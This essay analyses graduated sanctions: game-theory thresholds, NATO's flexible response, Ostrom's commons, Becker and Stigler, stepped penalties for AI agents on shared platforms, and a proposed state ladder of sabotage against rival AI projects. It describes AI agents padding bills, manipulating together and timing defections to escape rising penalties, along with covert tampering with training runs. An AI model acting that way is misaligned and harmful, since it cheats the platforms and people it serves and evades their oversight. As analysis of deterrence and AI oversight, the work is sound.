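If agents ignore a threat because they doubt anyone will carry it out, the natural remedy is a milder, more credible one. Graduated sanctions start with mild punishments, such as a warning or a fine, and get harsher as offences become more serious or are repeated. They solve the problem only if victims impose the mild punishments and offenders then stop.

### A sanction at a tenth of the cost

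In the repeated-game model, a victim B that loses 9 by removing a thief, with a discount factor δ of 0.9, tolerates any theft below 1 a round. Suppose B can instead fine the thief, losing 0.9 in time and paperwork. If the fine ends the theft for good, the tolerance threshold falls to 0.9 × (1 − 0.9) / 0.9 = 0.1. The most B can lose to forty-nine thieving partners then falls from almost 49 a round to less than 5.

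A fine may not end the theft for good, though. If a fine stops the theft only half the time, the threshold is 0.2. If the thief pauses after each fine and then starts again, the threshold depends on the length of the pause.

| B's sanction | Cost to B | How long the theft stops | Tolerance threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 9 | For good | 1 |
| Fine | 0.9 | For good | 0.1 |
| Fine | 0.9 | Five rounds | 0.24 |
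| Fine | 0.9 | One round | 1 |

When a fine stops theft for only one round, the sanction that uses fewer resources does no better than the one that uses more. A thief that knows this could take 0.5, pause for one round after each fine, and then resume, until B gives up.

B cannot easily deter such a thief by threatening removal as the next step. However many fines the thief has ignored, B would still lose 9 by removing it and only 4.5 over the future from a theft of 0.5. Each step has to be worth taking when B reaches it, unless the step is automatic or B would lose its reputation by stopping.

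Mild sanctions have a clearer advantage when B cannot see exactly what each partner takes. With the measurement error assumed earlier and a cutoff of 2, B would wrongly accuse about one of its forty-nine honest partners each round. B would initially lose about 10 a round from these mistakes if it removed each accused partner, but only about 1 if it fined them. B can therefore fine partners on weaker evidence than it would need to justify removing them. It would still need very long records to detect a partner taking 0.1, so very small thefts could continue.

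### NATO's flexible response

The United States and its allies tried a remedy of this kind. Critics of massive retaliation wanted stronger conventional forces and some tactical nuclear weapons, to give them options between all-out nuclear war and giving in. *Modeling Flexible Response* (Zagare and Kilgour, 2000) recounts that the Democrats pursued these changes under the name of flexible response after taking office in 1961, and that NATO formally adopted the policy in 1967 after long debate. The Soviet Union invaded no NATO member under either policy, so the record gives little evidence of whether the change helped.

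Frank Zagare, a political scientist, and Marc Kilgour, a mathematician, analysed the policy with a game that has two levels of conflict:

1. The Challenger leaves things as they are or makes a demand.
2. The Defender gives in, replies in kind or escalates.
3. If the Defender has escalated, the Challenger escalates too or backs down. If the Defender has replied in kind, the Challenger escalates or lets the limited conflict stand.
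4. If the Challenger has escalated against a reply in kind, the Defender escalates too or gives way.

The table uses the illustrative payoffs in *Explaining Limited Conflicts*. In this case, the Challenger would rather fight an all-out conflict than back down, and each side knows the other's preferences. The Defender gets 100 if the Challenger makes no demand and 50 if the Defender gives in to one.

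| What the Defender is willing to fight | Its payoff from replying in kind | Its payoff from escalating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited and all-out conflict | 60 | 30 | The Challenger makes no demand |
| Limited conflict only | 20 | 0 | The Defender gives in |
| All-out conflict only | 40 | 30 | The Defender gives in |
| Neither | 20 | 0 | The Defender gives in |

Only a Defender willing to fight both limited and all-out conflicts can deter a Challenger that is willing to fight all-out. A Defender that relies on massive retaliation gives in because escalating would bring the all-out conflict it wants to avoid. A Defender with only a limited reply gives in because the Challenger would respond by escalating. A Challenger unwilling to fight all-out makes no demand of any Defender, because the Defender could escalate at once and expect the Challenger to back down.

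Graduated sanctions look more promising in the threshold model because its thief cannot retaliate. An operator that fines an agent on its own platform faces roughly the same situation. A trading agent that fines its only supplier is more like the Defender, since the supplier can respond by ending all trade. For that agent, a mild sanction may be worse than none unless it can also credibly threaten a severe one.

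When both sides know each other's preferences, this game never produces a limited conflict, because either the Challenger makes no demand or the Defender gives in. Limited conflicts are most likely when the Challenger is unsure whether the Defender will reply in kind. If the Challenger makes a demand and the Defender unexpectedly does so, the Challenger infers that the Defender would probably go further. *Explaining Limited Conflicts* cites the Fashoda crisis of 1898, when France gave up its plan to control the upper Nile after Britain unexpectedly resisted. Agents may therefore clash more often when they are unsure whether a mild sanction will be applied than when they are sure either way, which is a reason for a platform to publish its penalties and apply them consistently.

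The case for flexible response is weaker than the table suggests. In *Assessing Competing Defense Postures*, Zagare and Kilgour (1995) assumed that the Defender was certain to make a limited reply, but that each side was unsure whether the other would fight all-out. They found that forces for limited conflict generally added little to the stability of deterrence, and that preparing to fight a limited war to the finish never benefited the Defender. Stability still depended mostly on how likely each side thought the other was to fight all-out.

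Zagare's *Perfect Deterrence Theory* concludes that a threat should be severe enough to deter but not so severe that nobody believes it. As evidence for graduated responses, it cites a 1988 study by Paul Huth, in which firm but flexible bargaining and tit-for-tat military moves were highly correlated with success in protecting allies. The correlation supports graduated responses, but governments may also have found it easier to be flexible in crises that were going to end well anyway.

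### The risk of a path upward

If people are willing to use a sanction, they will use it, and each use could start a larger conflict. The spiral theorists discussed in *Explaining Limited Conflicts* see escalation as largely automatic, so in their view small exchanges tend to grow whatever the two sides intend. Accidents like those in Schram's model could have the same effect.

Even a small chance of escalation can cancel the benefit of a small sanction. Suppose one fine in a thousand starts a quarrel that ends in disaster for B. If the disaster is the loss of future trade worth 190, B's expected loss from imposing a fine rises from 0.9 to 1.09, and the threshold rises only from 0.1 to 0.12. If the disaster is a loss of 9,000, the expected loss is 9.9 and the threshold is 1.1, higher than when B could only remove the thief. Graduated sanctions are therefore much safer for traders than for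 nuclear powers.

Adding a mild sanction can also make the severe one a weaker deterrent. The attacker in the earlier example gains 1 unless there is a catastrophe, in which case it loses 999. If the victim's only reply carries a 0.2% risk of catastrophe, the attack has an expected value of −1. If the victim also has a mild reply and uses it instead, the risk might fall to 0.02%. The attack is then worth 0.8 before counting the mild punishment, so that punishment must reduce the attacker's expected payoff by more than 0.8 to deter the attack.

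Zagare and Kilgour doubt that crises escalate so easily, noting that American and Soviet leaders were extremely cautious in the most acute crises of the Cold War. India's strikes on Pakistan since 2016 give some support to both sides of the argument, since they have grown larger without leading to nuclear war.

### Small fines in villages and large ones in law

The best evidence for graduated sanctions comes from people who share a resource. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared communities that had managed pastures, forests and irrigation canals for generations. In some Japanese villages, a patrolling villager who caught someone breaking the rules of the common forest could demand a little cash or sake. Offenders could also lose their tools and what they had gathered, and in the worst cases the village could banish them. In the irrigation districts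 around Valencia, Spain, fines were usually low.

Ostrom thought a small first penalty worked mainly by giving information. It showed the offender that others had noticed and reassured everyone else that cheats got caught, so they had less reason to cheat. A heavy fine on someone who had broken a rule in an emergency might only cause resentment.

Monitoring was often easy in these places. Farmers waiting for their turn at a canal, for example, had good reason to watch the farmer ahead of them. Offenders also had an incentive to comply because they expected to live among the same neighbours for the rest of their lives. An AI agent lacks that incentive if it forgets its last fine or its operator can open a new account. However, a platform that logs every transaction may be able to monitor its agents even more easily.

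Ostrom's cases do not isolate the effect of graduated sanctions, which are one of eight design principles she drew from the long-lived institutions. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) repeats her list, which also includes clear boundaries, accountable monitors and cheap ways of settling disputes. A community with several of these features might have done well with uniform fines. A 2010 review of 91 studies by Michael Cox and colleagues found the principles well supported overall, but that does not show how much of the success came from grading the penalties.

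Economists have also argued for the opposite policy. Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) treated offenders as people who weigh the gain from an offence against the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it. Catching people is expensive, while raising a fine costs almost nothing, so the simplest version of the argument favours a very high fine and few inspectors. George Stigler replied in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970) that if every offence brings the same punishment, an offender has no reason to choose a minor offence over a serious one.

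The platform described earlier catches one padded bill in a hundred, so a ban that costs the agent 190 amounts to an expected penalty of 1.9, whatever the size of the overcharge. An agent that can pad its bill by 1 or 2.5 will choose 2.5, because it then gains 0.6 on average, while padding by 1 would lose it 0.9. If the platform replaces the ban with a fine of 20 for small overcharges, the expected penalty for padding by 1 falls to 0.2, and the agent does better with the smaller overcharge, which earns it 0.8.

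The same change makes petty cheating profitable for agents that previously could not gain by cheating. Stigler's argument is a reason to punish small offences lightly, but doing so means tolerating some of them to prevent larger ones. Stigler also assumes that the authorities will impose whatever penalty they announce, while the stability–instability paradox starts from the doubt that they will. A platform that wanted to stop both offences could catch two padded bills in a hundred instead of one, and charge a fine of 100 for the small overcharge. The expected penalties would then be 2 for the small overcharge and 3.8 for the large one, each more than the offence earns.

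### Stepped penalties for AI agents

*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes rules for a knowledge base that many AI agents write and review together. Offending agents first receive warnings, then limits on how fast they can act, then a loss of privileges, and finally a ban. Coordinated manipulation counts for more than a single bad contribution. At the higher steps, the system also notifies the agent's operator, who can pause and fix the agent.

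Johnson designed these penalties to contain agents as well as deter them. Limiting an agent's speed reduces the damage it can do, whether or not it remembers being punished. This addresses one weakness of small fines, which only briefly stop an offender that does not learn. A faulty agent goes into quarantine, where its votes count for less and its work joins a low-priority queue. Quarantine does not count as an offence, but the ordinary penalties apply once its time limit passes.

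The ladder of sanctions remains untested. Johnson simulated 100 scripted agents of seven kinds, including malicious ones and ones that built up trust before exploiting it, and ran each of two populations 30 times, for 500 rounds each time. According to the paper, no agent accumulated enough violations to receive even the lowest sanction, so switching the sanctions off changed nothing. The thresholds may have been too lenient, or the reputation system may have limited the offenders first. However, the paper also reports that 3.3% of honest or faulty agents in one population, and 6.8% in the other, received a second-level sanction or higher, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that no agent was sanctioned.

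The simulation did apply a milder penalty, gradually reducing the voting weight of agents whose votes went against the final decisions. Without this penalty, the proportion of accepted entries that were good fell from 82.6% to 79.4% in the less hostile population and from 80.7% to 73.8% in the more hostile one. The software reduced the weight automatically, so no victim had to decide whether punishing was worthwhile. Because the agents followed scripts, these results are evidence that a graduated penalty can limit the harm agents do, but not that it can persuade them to behave better.

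Harré analyzes stepped penalties theoretically, in a prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs are years in jail. Two players who cooperate get 1 year each, and two who defect get 2 each. If only one defects, that player goes free and the other gets 3 years. Defecting therefore always saves a player 1 year. Harré adds a penalty of λ × k years to each defection, where k is the number of times the player has defected before and λ sets how steeply penalties rise. Once λ × k exceeds 1, cooperating is better whatever the other player does.

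The first few defections still benefit the defector. If λ is 0.4, the first defection saves 1 year, the second 0.6 and the third 0.2, while a fourth would add 0.2. Harré expects agents that plan ahead to avoid accumulating penalties. In this version, however, a player receives the higher penalty only if it defects again, so a player whose partner keeps cooperating can defect three times, save 1.8 years and then cooperate for ever. An agent that can easily open a new account can do this repeatedly. Harré suggests letting k decline over time so that players can recover from mistakes, but this would also make occasional defection worthwhile again.

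An institution outside the game imposes the penalty in this example, so the example does not address whether a victim would be willing to do so. The example is an illustration, and Harré did not run it with agents.

Financial markets already limit trading software with circuit breakers, which automatically halt trading when prices move too sharply. Harré compares these with Ostrom's graduated sanctions, but they resemble Johnson's containment more closely because a market-wide halt stops honest and dishonest traders alike.

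### Sabotage between states building AI

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose a ladder for states instead of agents. They argue that a state that tried to dominate its rivals through advanced AI should expect them to disable the project, and they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The steps are:

1. Espionage against the people and companies building the system.
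2. Covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data or quietly degrading a training run.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supplies.
4. Physical attacks on those sites.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make this escalation ladder clear to one another, so that nobody mistakes a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war. They also want states to improve their cyberattacks, which would reduce the need for physical ones. These are reasonable responses to the problem of threats that are not credible, since a government might well corrupt a rival's training run even if it would not bomb its data centre.

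However, covert sabotage deters further attempts only if the victim suspects sabotage. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, and Hendrycks and colleagues consider this an advantage because it gives attackers cover. But a state that blames a software fault does not learn that its rival will punish the next attempt. The sabotage may still delay the project, just as Johnson's speed limits restrain an agent without memory.

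The two-level game suggests another difficulty. If a state is willing to sabotage its rival but visibly unwilling to go further, a determined rival may retaliate and press on. If the state's threats to go further do seem credible, each act of sabotage risks starting an escalation. The stability–instability paradox would predict frequent espionage and sabotage between states that both regard open attacks as too dangerous, which supporters of the proposal may be willing to accept.

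Critics question whether states could apply the ladder at the right time. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that a rival's progress towards superintelligence is harder to observe than the proposal assumes. A state could miss the signs and act too late, or misread them and attack an ordinary commercial project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept that carefully designed deterrence might help prevent a race but prefer international cooperation. They count preventive war among the catastrophic risks of such a race, because a state that expects its rival to use AI to dominate it has a reason to attack first.

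The mutual-sabotage ladder is only a proposal. Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage with Stuxnet, the computer worm aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the episode is weak evidence about sabotage between states that can destroy each other. They also suggest that AI systems could inspect a rival's data centres and report only whether the rival was building a destabilising model, which would make its projects easier to observe. They describe these inspections as speculative but increasingly plausible.
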